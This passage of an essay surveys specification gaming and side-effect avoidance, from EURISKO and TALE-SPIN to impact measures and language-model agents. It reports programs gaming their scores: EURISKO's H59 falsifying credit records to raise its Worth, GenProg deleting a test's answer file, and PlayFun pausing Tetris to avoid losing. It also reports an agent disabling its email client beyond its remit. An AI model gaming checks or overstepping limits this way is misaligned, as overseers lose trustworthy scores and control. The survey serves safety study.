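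In the table example, the word "dishes" might lead the robot to retrieve the fact that dishes break, and then the goal of keeping them whole. Luria's planner for Unix advice later did something like this when a plan to delete files triggered a stored concern about losing their contents. In both cases the user doesn't have to mention the goal, but it must already be in memory, and something in the situation has to trigger it.

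Simon acknowledged that a late decision may undo an earlier one after the architect has forgotten the reason for it, and that some important requirements may never come to mind. He called such unwanted side effects unavoidable in complex design. He also said that researchers had little experience with memories of the size he had in mind, so his claim that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms was a forecast. His main evidence was that existing programs already did some of what he described on a small scale. One early chess program, for example, pursued goals such as king safety only when features of the position made them relevant.

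### Incomplete goals and capable machines

The critics had good evidence that people can't write most goals completely in advance. Garfinkel's students couldn't finish explaining one conversation, and Simon, who was defending AI, concluded that the goals for a house can't be fully written in advance either. But architects routinely work from incomplete instructions, so it doesn't follow that a machine given an incomplete goal must fail.

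Whether a machine given a written goal fails depends on what other information it can consult and how well it can use that information. The copier help system that Suchman studied had a few sensors and a fixed plan. A machine that could hear the users and understand their question might have told them to load the other pages. Suchman didn't claim to have ruled out such a machine, and treated the gap between a plan and the actual situation as something designers had to investigate. Smith also declined to argue that a responsible computer was impossible in principle, though he thought the AI of 1985 was very far from being one.

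Dreyfus based his claim about what computers can't do on their need for definite data and strict rules. The obvious test today is language models, which don't rely on rules that somebody wrote for each situation.

Wiener's warning about machines that act quickly and irrevocably applies even to a machine that retrieves goals as well as an architect does. An architect who remembers the heating late can redraw the plans, but Simon observed that a chess player can't take back a real move. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

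## Did symbolic systems exploit their specifications?

The critics had good reason to think that people can't state most goals completely. Whether working symbolic programs ever exploited the gaps, by scoring well in ways nobody had intended, is a separate historical question. The best-documented example of a program that did is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed between 1976 and the early 1980s, before he began Cyc. Unlike most symbolic programs of the time, it could rewrite its own rules.

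### How EURISKO scored its ideas

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started from elementary set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers by modifying and combining concepts it already had. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM became less productive after about 200 discoveries, with the share of worthwhile new concepts falling from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics, or rules of thumb, suited sets but not the numbers it had moved on to.

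He therefore wanted a program that could improve its heuristics as well. EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit" with labelled slots, and each heuristic was also a unit (Lenat, 1983). One heuristic was to try generalising any operator the program had often used successfully. Heuristics counted as operators, so EURISKO could generalise them too. In one run it generalised a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version passed its first test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the old one. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that ruled out that kind of change.

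EURISKO's units had usefulness scores, called Worth, from 0 to 1000. When the program worked on a space war game, it had a unit for energy guns with a Worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to these guns, and their Worth fell to 100. EURISKO scored the unit separately from the guns. The unit's score fell only from 500 to 400, because the program had spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. Another slot, MyCreator, recorded which person or heuristic had created the unit.

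Lenat wanted useful discoveries and used Worth as a proxy for them, much as Samuel used an advantage in pieces as a proxy for winning at checkers. Samuel's program could raise its score only by moving pieces on the board, but EURISKO's heuristics could also change the records from which the program calculated their scores.

### The rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat writes that this caused some excitement, but nobody could see at first why it was so good. Careful monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson's account is slightly different, with H59 searching the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and putting its name in their MyCreator slots, but in both accounts it contributed nothing to the discoveries.

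H59 is a clear case of specification gaming. Lenat meant to reward heuristics that led to good discoveries, but the score depended on a record of which heuristic had made each discovery, and H59 falsified that record. The table-clearing robot would do something similar if it threw a cloth over the dishes to hide them from its camera.

Johnson calls H59 a heuristic that "in effect, had learned how to cheat". The qualifier "in effect" matters because EURISKO did not need to represent the idea of cheating. The program produced many variations on its heuristics and favoured those with high scores. A variation that happened to add its own name to other heuristics' work would score highly and be favoured, just as a useful one would.

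Lenat found this type of behaviour particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. This could stop a heuristic from interfering with the scoring, but it didn't make Worth a better measure of usefulness. If the scoring overrated some kind of worthless conjecture, a heuristic that produced many such conjectures could still score highly without modifying the protected code.

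Lenat describes a second bug as even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to eliminate them. This heuristic was one of the first to be eliminated, which solved the problem. The bug was a bad generalisation rather than specification gaming, since the heuristic didn't gain a high score by marking the others for elimination. Only the order of the deletions prevented it from doing a lot of damage.

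EURISKO also damaged its own code by following a reasonable-sounding general heuristic, which was to replace a function wherever possible with another that could "often" do the same job using fewer resources. Lisp has a function called EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, and a faster one called EQ, which checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO went through its code replacing EQUAL with EQ. A few changes were improvements, but most were "downright bugs". The heuristic accounted for the time saved and how often the replacement worked, but not for the consequences when it failed.

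### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous through a tournament for the science-fiction war game Traveller, in which each entrant designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He entered 146 concepts by hand, on subjects such as armour and weapons, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO made fleets fight in simulation, looked for rules that distinguished winning designs from losing ones, and used them to design more fleets. Johnson reports about 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament. By the time Lenat wrote his paper in 1982, the work had taken 1,300 hours of computing.

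The game's designers had concluded from their mathematical model of it that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet had 96 smaller ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost five, which was a quarter of its fleet. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

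So far this is a good strategy that most people had missed, but other features of the fleet depended on oddities in the rules. If a hit killed members of a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough, whereas a ship with exactly 99 people would have been left with 10. Most of the ships also had a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage, because the rules distributed hits unrealistically.

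The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. EURISKO had discovered its value by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulated battle. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent how he would use this ship if he were losing. The rules allowed him to leave it alone at the front while he withdrew and repaired the rest of his fleet, then effectively restart the battle. He could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

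The organisers banned repairs for 1982, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, and according to Johnson they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. But EURISKO's more general heuristics still applied, including one that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Most ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour, and the fleet won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

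Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers hadn't foreseen, and thought that few of them would apply to real naval design. This didn't bother him, because he had wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about warfare. The contests are a less clear-cut case than H59, because the fleets exploited the organisers' specification but did exactly what EURISKO's own user wanted.

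Lenat also gave EURISKO a good deal of help. He let it run overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the victory 60/40 between himself and the program, and said that neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, but Lenat recognised that some of them mattered and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. He was therefore helping to choose which loopholes to pursue. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, which suggests that another entrant had found some of the same loopholes without EURISKO.

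Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense was an advantage. People designed fleets by analogy with real life, so they produced the reasonable fleets the organisers expected, while EURISKO had few preconceptions. He suggested that the program might have "arrived" when it first failed to win.

That is only partly convincing. A program with common sense might have overlooked the trick with the crew, as most people presumably did. But if it noticed the trick and its goal was still to win, knowing that the trick was absurd would give it no reason to avoid using it. The program would need another goal as well, such as playing the game as its designers intended.

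### What the recovered code allows people to check

For decades hardly anyone could check Lenat's account, because he kept the source code private and later said he no longer had a copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, White_Flame describes finding the code in November 2023 by searching for file names from Lenat's doctoral thesis. The search led to SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford files, where Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death earlier that year.

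EURISKO now runs again under Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for starting it. Anyone who learns its old dialect of Lisp can watch it work, read how it assigned Worth, see what its heuristics could modify and look for the protected code.

This doesn't yet confirm the most interesting episodes. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports finding H59 or repeating the fleet contests. The archive contains the Traveller files, but they are not clearly separated from the rest. Lenat chose each morning which heuristics to keep, and even a complete copy would not reproduce those choices, so a new run might well produce a different fleet.

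The H59 story therefore still depends on Lenat's account. Johnson interviewed Lenat and probably heard the story from him, so Johnson's version isn't independent evidence. But Lenat presented H59 as a bug in his own program, in a paper otherwise about the program's successes, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

Later retellings are less reliable. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list kept by the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna, says that EURISKO exploited the rules by building many "stationary and defenseless ships". Lenat's paper describes the 1981 ships as slow but heavily armoured, and the 1982 ships as unarmoured but very fast. The list also attributes the false authorship to a "game-playing agent", but Lenat discussed H59 as part of EURISKO's work on heuristics in general.

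### TALE-SPIN's failed stories

TALE-SPIN, another symbolic program, is well known for absurd results, but for a different reason. James Meehan wrote it at Yale University in the 1970s to make up stories like Aesop's fables. It gave animal characters goals, such as getting food when they were hungry, and simulated what they did to achieve them. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) reproduces several of its stories that went wrong.

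In one TALE-SPIN story, an ant called Henry walks to a river bank where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, can't call for help, and drowns. A reader expects Bill to see this and rescue him. Apparently the program had no way for Bill to notice the accident unless Henry told him about it.

Another version ends with the words "Gravity drowned." Montfort and Kusnick explain in *Off the Beaten Plot* that Meehan had implemented gravity as a character. This was presumably a convenient way to represent falling, since something had to move Henry into the river, but it also meant that rules about characters in rivers could apply to gravity.

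These are failures of the domain model. TALE-SPIN's characters drowned because the program worked out the consequences of a set of facts and rules that was incomplete or too broad in places, not because drowning them earned a better score. MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient for much the same reason.

The story of the fox and the crow comes closer to a failure of goal specification. In Aesop's fable, the fox flatters the crow into singing, so that it drops its cheese. In TALE-SPIN's version, the crow notices that it is holding some cheese, becomes hungry and swallows it. The fox walks over to the crow, and the story ends. Eating the cheese is a good plan for a hungry crow, but Meehan wanted a fable, and nothing in the crow's goals required the fox to have a chance to trick it. Even here, the program wasn't searching for an easy way to satisfy a definition of a good story, so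 this is hard to call specification gaming.

These stories also show how anecdotes can distort the historical record, since a funny failure can circulate for decades without showing how often the program failed. Meehan recalled in Grand Text Auto (2006) that the "mis-spun tales" went up on the corridor walls, and he gave them a chapter in his thesis. They became better known than the stories that worked. Grand Text Auto (2008) points out that the literary critic Espen Aarseth judged TALE-SPIN a device "that does not work" from a selection of these failures.

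### Why there are so few cases from planners

The famous examples of planners exploiting a specification are mostly hypothetical, though planners would seem more likely than TALE-SPIN to do so because they search for any sequence of actions that satisfies a goal. The softbot that deleted irreplaceable files to free disk space was a scenario Weld and Etzioni made up, and so was the Unix adviser's "rm *". The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was real, but it was following a rule it had learned from its user's answers, not searching for an easy way to satisfy a goal.

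Krakovna's list gives some idea of how rare documented cases are. She says in her introduction to it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that the list is meant to be comprehensive and to cover behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. The copy contains about 60 cases, and only the two EURISKO ones come from the symbolic AI of this period. Most of the other early cases involve programs that learned or evolved. For example, simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed in 1994 grew very tall and fell over.

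The list includes a real case of a program deleting a file, but the program, GenProg, wasn't a planner. It repaired faulty software by an evolutionary process, trying changes and keeping those that did well on tests. One test compared the software's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the software output nothing. When another test checked only whether a program's output was sorted, GenProg made the program output an empty list.

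The list may miss some cases. It draws on earlier collections and readers' suggestions, and machine learning researchers are more likely to contribute examples from their own field. A planning researcher who got an absurd plan in 1985 probably treated it as a mistake in the domain model, corrected it and published nothing.

But there is also reason to think that such plans really were uncommon. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that people have often written a planner's domain model and its goal together. The goal then covers exactly the parts of the model they want to change or keep the same, and the model may include only the effects that matter for achieving that goal. A 1980s researcher would probably have given the table-clearing robot just two actions, opening the cupboard and putting the dishes away. The shortest plan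 would then have been the one its owner wanted.

Hand-built domains also often lacked symbols for most side effects, as Klassen and colleagues had suspected in their earlier paper. If a planner's model contains no vases, the robot may still break one while crossing the room. That is a side effect, but the planner hasn't exploited a gap in the goal, because in the model, a route through the vase is no different from one that avoids it.

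The researchers' own tests didn't expose the problem either. Klassen and colleagues note that the International Planning Competition's benchmarks treat the goals as complete specifications of what people want. Any plan that reaches the goal therefore counts as correct. To study side effects, they had to add them to the domains by hand. In one domain, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. If the goal is only to reach the factory, the planner doesn't have to clean up the oil.

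### Which systems could exploit a specification

EURISKO could exploit its specification because it was searching for high scores in a very large space of fleet designs that nobody had explored. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 design choices. Lenat picked the game partly for this large, unexplored space, which also made it likely that the rules had unknown loopholes.

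MYCIN, by contrast, chose drugs from lists that specialists had already ranked. Its advice could be dangerous, as in the cholera case, but it did not invent new treatments and keep those that scored well. Expert systems like this had no way to exploit their specifications, even when they failed their users badly.

A planner could exploit a gap in its goal only if its domain model contained an unwanted way of achieving that goal. The table-clearing robot does so once somebody adds an action for pushing the dishes off the table. It still couldn't do what EURISKO's H59 did, because no action in an ordinary STRIPS domain can change the goal or the procedure that checks it. EURISKO's heuristics could alter the records behind their own scores because Lenat had deliberately given them access to the program's code.

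Specification gaming requires neither learning nor self-modification. Krakovna's list includes PlayFun, a 2013 program that played old video games by trying sequences of button presses in an emulator and choosing those that led to good scores. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely. PlayFun used a look-ahead search much like Samuel's, though it derived its scoring from recordings of a person playing. Samuel's program couldn't have avoided defeat this way because he had given it only the legal moves of checkers, whereas the emulator gave PlayFun every button on the controller, including the one that paused the game.

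Planners may lose the protection that hand-built domains gave them. Klassen and colleagues expect more use of models learned from data, which may contain far more fluents than a person would write for one task. Someone setting a goal may not know everything in such a model, and may expect the planner to fill in the rest with common sense. The planner would then have many more ways of reaching the goal that nobody had considered. But with more fluents it could also represent that the vase is broken, which it must do to avoid breaking it.

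## Is avoiding side effects the frame problem again?

A planner whose domain model includes broken vases can predict that an action will break one, but it still needs a reason to avoid that action. Several alignment researchers have connected avoiding side effects with the frame problem, the problem of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues wrote in a footnote that avoiding side effects "seems related" to it, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also call the two problems related in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) go further in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* and describe side-effect avoidance as a version of the frame problem. If the two problems were the same, the logicists' solutions would already have solved most of the problem of making incomplete goals safe.

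### What the two problems share

In both problems, a designer states a few things and leaves many more unsaid. Someone writing a domain model wants to describe what actions change without listing everything they leave alone, and someone who gives the table-clearing robot the goal *table-clear* has mentioned one fluent out of six. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) calls the unmentioned part of a goal its "frame properties" and compares it to program verification, where a specification has to list the many quantities that a program does not change. This comparison is probably the best argument for treating the two problems as one, because a statement in a specification such as "the program does not change the customer's balance" is both a description and a requirement.

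Both problems also suggest the same default, that nothing else changes. STRIPS predicts that anything not on an action's lists will stay the same. A planner could similarly avoid side effects by trying to preserve anything not in its goal. Amodei and colleagues gave a reason to expect this to work fairly well: the present state of the world may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to do harm than good.

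Both defaults also depend on how somebody has divided the world into properties. Fodor made this point about prediction with his "fridgeons", the particles that exist while his fridge is on. Amodei and colleagues made it about penalties for change, noting that a spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents it. If the representation includes the position of each blade, a robot penalised for change has a reason to stop the fan.

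### A correct prediction can still break the vase

The frame problem is about what an action does leave unchanged, while avoiding side effects is about what it should leave unchanged. The difference appears when the default is wrong. If a model predicts that the dishes will stay whole and they break, its author should correct the model. If the model predicts that they will break and they do, it needs no correction, even if they should have stayed whole.

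Successor state axioms therefore wouldn't protect the dishes. Bacchus and colleagues describe a reasonable solution to the frame problem as a systematic procedure for generating all the frame axioms from the effect axioms. With such a procedure, the table-clearing robot can derive that the push leaves the cupboard shut, but the derivation uses no information about whether the robot's owner minds losing the dishes.

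Exceptions to the two defaults also have different sources. Whether an egg breaks when someone cracks it is a matter of physics, but whether a robot ought to break it depends on the task. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a mistake, because the omelette requires broken eggs.

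Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accept that avoiding side effects is linked to the frame problem, but one of their arguments counts heavily against the two being the same. They consider an agent that is penalised for any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In a chaotic environment, even moving around can change the weather in small ways. An agent that predicts badly will miss most of these consequences. One with a powerful physics engine will foresee them, and every action will look so disruptive that the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend worse prediction, since an agent that can't foresee harm can't avoid it. But if avoiding side effects were the same problem as the frame problem, better prediction would not make it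 harder.

Some side effects do come from bad predictions. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that any model of a complex real setting, whether handwritten or learned, leaves things out. A robot whose model contains no vases can't predict that it will break one, so it needs a better model first.

### Changed facts, blocked goals and blocked plans

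*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al., 2022) is a useful test because it assumes that the domain model is right and only the goal is incomplete. Bad predictions therefore cannot be the cause of side effects, and solving the frame problem cannot do any more to prevent them. The paper defines three kinds of side effect.

A fluent side effect is a fact that a plan changes. Where I is the starting state and G is the goal, a fluent f is a side effect if it is true at the end of the plan but is in neither I nor G. If f was in I and is false at the end, ¬f is a side effect. A plan is "fluent-preserving" if no other plan that reaches the goal has fewer fluent side effects.

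The other two definitions concern agents that share the environment. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal from the starting state but can't once the plan is finished. It has a policy side effect if the agent could have achieved the goal by following a particular policy (a rule that selects an action in each state) but that policy no longer works after the plan. Closing one of two roads into a town is a policy side effect for a driver who always takes that road, but not a goal side effect, because she can still take the other. A plan that blocks a goal also blocks every policy for reaching it.

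Under these definitions, how bad a change is depends on whom it affects. If a robot finishes its work still holding a screwdriver, this may suit the robot's next task but obstruct everyone else's. For the same reason, Klassen and colleagues thought it was not enough for an agent to preserve its own abilities. A tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can easily get it back, but a shorter one can't.

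Their main example is a truck that leaks oil on every cell of the map it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals.

The truck can also clean as many as three cells. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so the only goal it blocks is reaching the wood. But two of the animals' three original plans still fail, because the beaver can't reach the wood and the raccoon has to take a different route to the fountain.

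### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues used an existing planner to find such plans instead of writing a new one. They translated, or compiled, each problem into one where some actions have a cost, so that the lowest-cost plan would also have the fewest side effects.

For fluent side effects, the translation adds a check for each fluent that is not in the goal. Once the goal holds, the planner performs a special *end* action, after which only these checks are possible. A check adds a penalty of 1 if the fluent's value differs from its value at the start, and no penalty otherwise. The new goal requires every check to be done, so the planner can't avoid a penalty by skipping one.

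The table-clearing robot has five fluents to tick off:

| Fluent | Cost after putting the dishes away | Cost after pushing them off |
|---|---|---|
| on-table | 1 | 1 |
| in-cupboard | 1 | 0 |
| on-floor | 0 | 1 |
| whole | 0 | 1 |
| cupboard-open | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** |

The two plans cost the same, so the planner may not choose the cupboard. Klassen and colleagues mention that a designer could give some fluents more weight. If a change to *whole* costs 5, pushing the dishes off costs 7 and the robot will use the cupboard. But the domain model doesn't determine that weight, so the robot's owner has to supply it.

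To check for goal side effects, the planner uses a list of agent-goal pairs. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner copies the state of the world and looks for a way for the beaver to reach the tree. It then restores the copy and tests the next goal, reaching the wood, and so on through the list. The plan's penalty is the total weight of the blocked goals. If each weight is the probability that a given animal will pursue a given goal next, the plan with the lowest penalty is the one least likely to block that next goal.

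For policy side effects, the planner works backwards through each animal's original plan to find what must be true at each stage for the remaining steps to succeed. If the state after the truck's journey meets the conditions for at least one stage, that item adds no penalty. Klassen and colleagues proved that, in all three translations, the plans with the lowest total penalty correspond exactly to those with the lowest side-effect scores.

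### What the tests found

They tried this on the truck problem and on versions of three domains from the International Planning Competition. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes the three domains, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles, and hoists store crates. They used ten distinct problems, and two more that repeated one of the storage problems with irrelevant objects added. The totals below add up the results for the ten distinct problems. A dash means the paper doesn't report the number.

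| Type of planning | Fluent side effects | Original plans blocked, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Minimising fluent side effects | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Minimising blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
| Minimising blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising fluent side effects reduced the number of changes by about a third, which is unsurprising because a planner should do well on the score it minimises. The number of blocked plans fell by less than a fifth. This second result is more informative because it shows that changing fewer things did little to protect what other agents want to do.

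In the truck problem, minimising fluent side effects reduced them from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three goals. Counting fluents gives the planner no reason to clean the cells that the animals need. In one floor-painting problem, the number of changes fell from six to two, but the new plan blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. Robots in this domain can't stand on painted tiles, so one badly placed tile may matter more than several other changes. Minimising blocked plans in the truck problem produced a route that blocked only one of the animals' plans, while the route in the paper's illustration blocked two.

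Ten small problems are not much evidence, and Klassen and colleagues warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on the domain. Minimising blocked goals was also much slower than ordinary planning, taking between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, plus the time for the translation, compared with about half a second. In one storage problem, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones increased the translation time from about one second to about 50.

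The method also needs a list of the goals that other agents might have, which the researchers wrote by hand. A plan that protects these goals may interfere with others that aren't on the list. The method also considers only the next goal that another agent pursues, not a series of them.

### When other things change too

Amodei and colleagues objected to minimising all change for a different reason. They called penalising the distance between the present state and the initial one a "very naive approach", because the agent would then resist every source of change, including nature and people.

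This matters less in classical planning, which assumes that nothing happens except the planner's own actions. In the truck problem, the animals move only after the truck has finished, so the truck cannot stop them to keep the map as it was. Minimising change still did badly there, because it treated all changed fluents as equally important.

Where other things do move, researchers have observed the behaviour Amodei and colleagues predicted. Shah and colleagues simulated a room with a toy train running around a track and penalised a robot for departures from the initial state. The robot immediately broke the train, which kept the train in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and under some penalties based on the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt.

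One remedy is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the comparison counts an intact vase as a deviation. After collecting the reward, the agent therefore put the vase back on the belt.

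Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the outcome only with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent sometimes ought to undo what it has done. For example, if it opens the front door to go shopping, it should close the door behind it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Under the revised comparison, the agent is penalised for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

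### Impact measures

These comparisons belong to a line of research on impact measures, which penalise an agent for its overall effect on the world so that nobody has to list every harm. They come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Krakovna and colleagues' version, relative reachability, measures the future states that an action puts out of reach:

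d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum covers every state x in the set S of possible states, s is the current state, and s′ is the state used for comparison. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms and a vase can be whole or broken, which gives four possible states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole but only two once it is broken, so breaking it gives d = 2/4 = 0.5. Walking into the next room leaves d at 0, because the robot can walk back.

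With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the comparison state, gives the maximum penalty as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the second.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a more general measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Instead of counting states, they gave the agent a set of additional goals and penalised changes in how well it could pursue them. For N such goals, the penalty for taking action a in state s is proportional to

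(1/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under goal i after that action. The additional goals can be arbitrary. The idea is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal that its designers should have given it.

Turner and colleagues then tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. In three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted, a plain penalty for changed cells prevented side effects well, though it usually reduced the agent's reward. In the fourth task, new yellow cells kept appearing, and an agent with the plain penalty wandered erratically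 and usually earned nothing. With the attainable utility penalty and one additional goal, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. When the researchers made this penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted this kind of penalty to language-model agents. They replaced the additional goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models.

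### What a list of changes leaves open

*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) calls the ramification problem the "dual" of the frame problem. Solutions to the two problems let a program list what each plan will change, directly or indirectly. A dont-disturb constraint, a weight on broken dishes and a count of blocked goals all require this list.

But even a complete list of changes doesn't establish which ones matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the total mass of its waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless gas. Even if the system predicts both outcomes perfectly, it will choose the toxic reaction because that waste has less mass. Giving the right value to each kind of waste would solve this, but Lindner and colleagues describe specifying such values in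 general as an open problem. Arbital's *Low impact* calls the question of which variables an agent should leave undisturbed "value-laden". The article's hope is that an agent could learn simply to disturb less, without a complete answer to that question.

Prediction can provide some evidence about values, however. Shah and colleagues had a robot infer what people care about from the state in which it finds a room. If a vase is intact where somebody has been walking, that person probably took care not to break it. The robot can infer this only if it knows that walking into a vase breaks it, so the method depends on a good model of what actions change. In the toy train simulation, the method correctly concluded that the train should stay unbroken but that its position didn't matter. But the robot broke a vase that stood where the person would never have walked, because an intact vase there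 was no evidence of care.

Language-model agents face the same question about which changes matter. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent that signs its user up for a credit card to get a better price on a flight it has to book. The paper recommends that agents tell users about important side effects, particularly those that are surprising or violate social norms, but an agent needs some grasp of what people care about to identify which side effects are important.

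Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, report a real case in which both prediction and judgement failed. An agent that was supposed to keep some information confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. With a better model of the email system, the agent could have predicted that this wouldn't delete anything, but it would still have had to judge whether keeping the secret was worth losing the use of email.

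## Has common sense learned from data removed the trouble?

The agent that disabled its email client to keep a secret had far more general knowledge than any symbolic program. It ran on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then to respond to requests as people want. Such a model learns from what people have written that dishes break, so nobody has to tell it. If symbolic programs went wrong mainly for lack of background knowledge, as Lenat believed, language models should have removed most of the trouble.

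### What language models supply

Common sense learned from data has removed the trouble in many ordinary cases. A current model asked how to treat cholera will recommend replacing the patient's fluids, and one asked for more disk space is unlikely to suggest deleting everything. A model can also explain why physicians avoid giving tetracycline to young children and discuss when they might give it anyway. Cyc's staff spent decades entering this kind of knowledge by hand.

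A language model can also help the table-clearing robot. Klassen and colleagues' method needed a person to specify how much worse a broken dish is than an open cupboard. The model can supply a sensible figure, or compare the two plans directly and recommend the one that leaves the cupboard open.

Knowledge of what is usual would be a handicap if models couldn't set it aside in a household that does things differently. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of everyday social behaviour between people and robots, checked this by reversing the norms it gave the models. In 57 cases a model had passed under the original norms, and in 56 of them it also passed under the reversed ones. The comparison leaves out cases that the models failed the first time, and the test stated the norms, so the models didn't have to work out which ones applied. But they were clearly doing more than repeating what people normally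 do.

### The genie that knows

The main objection is older than the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a specified outcome come about. Its user wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he specifies that she should end up far from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her out would satisfy this. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him, and this outcome scores very well because he can no longer press it.

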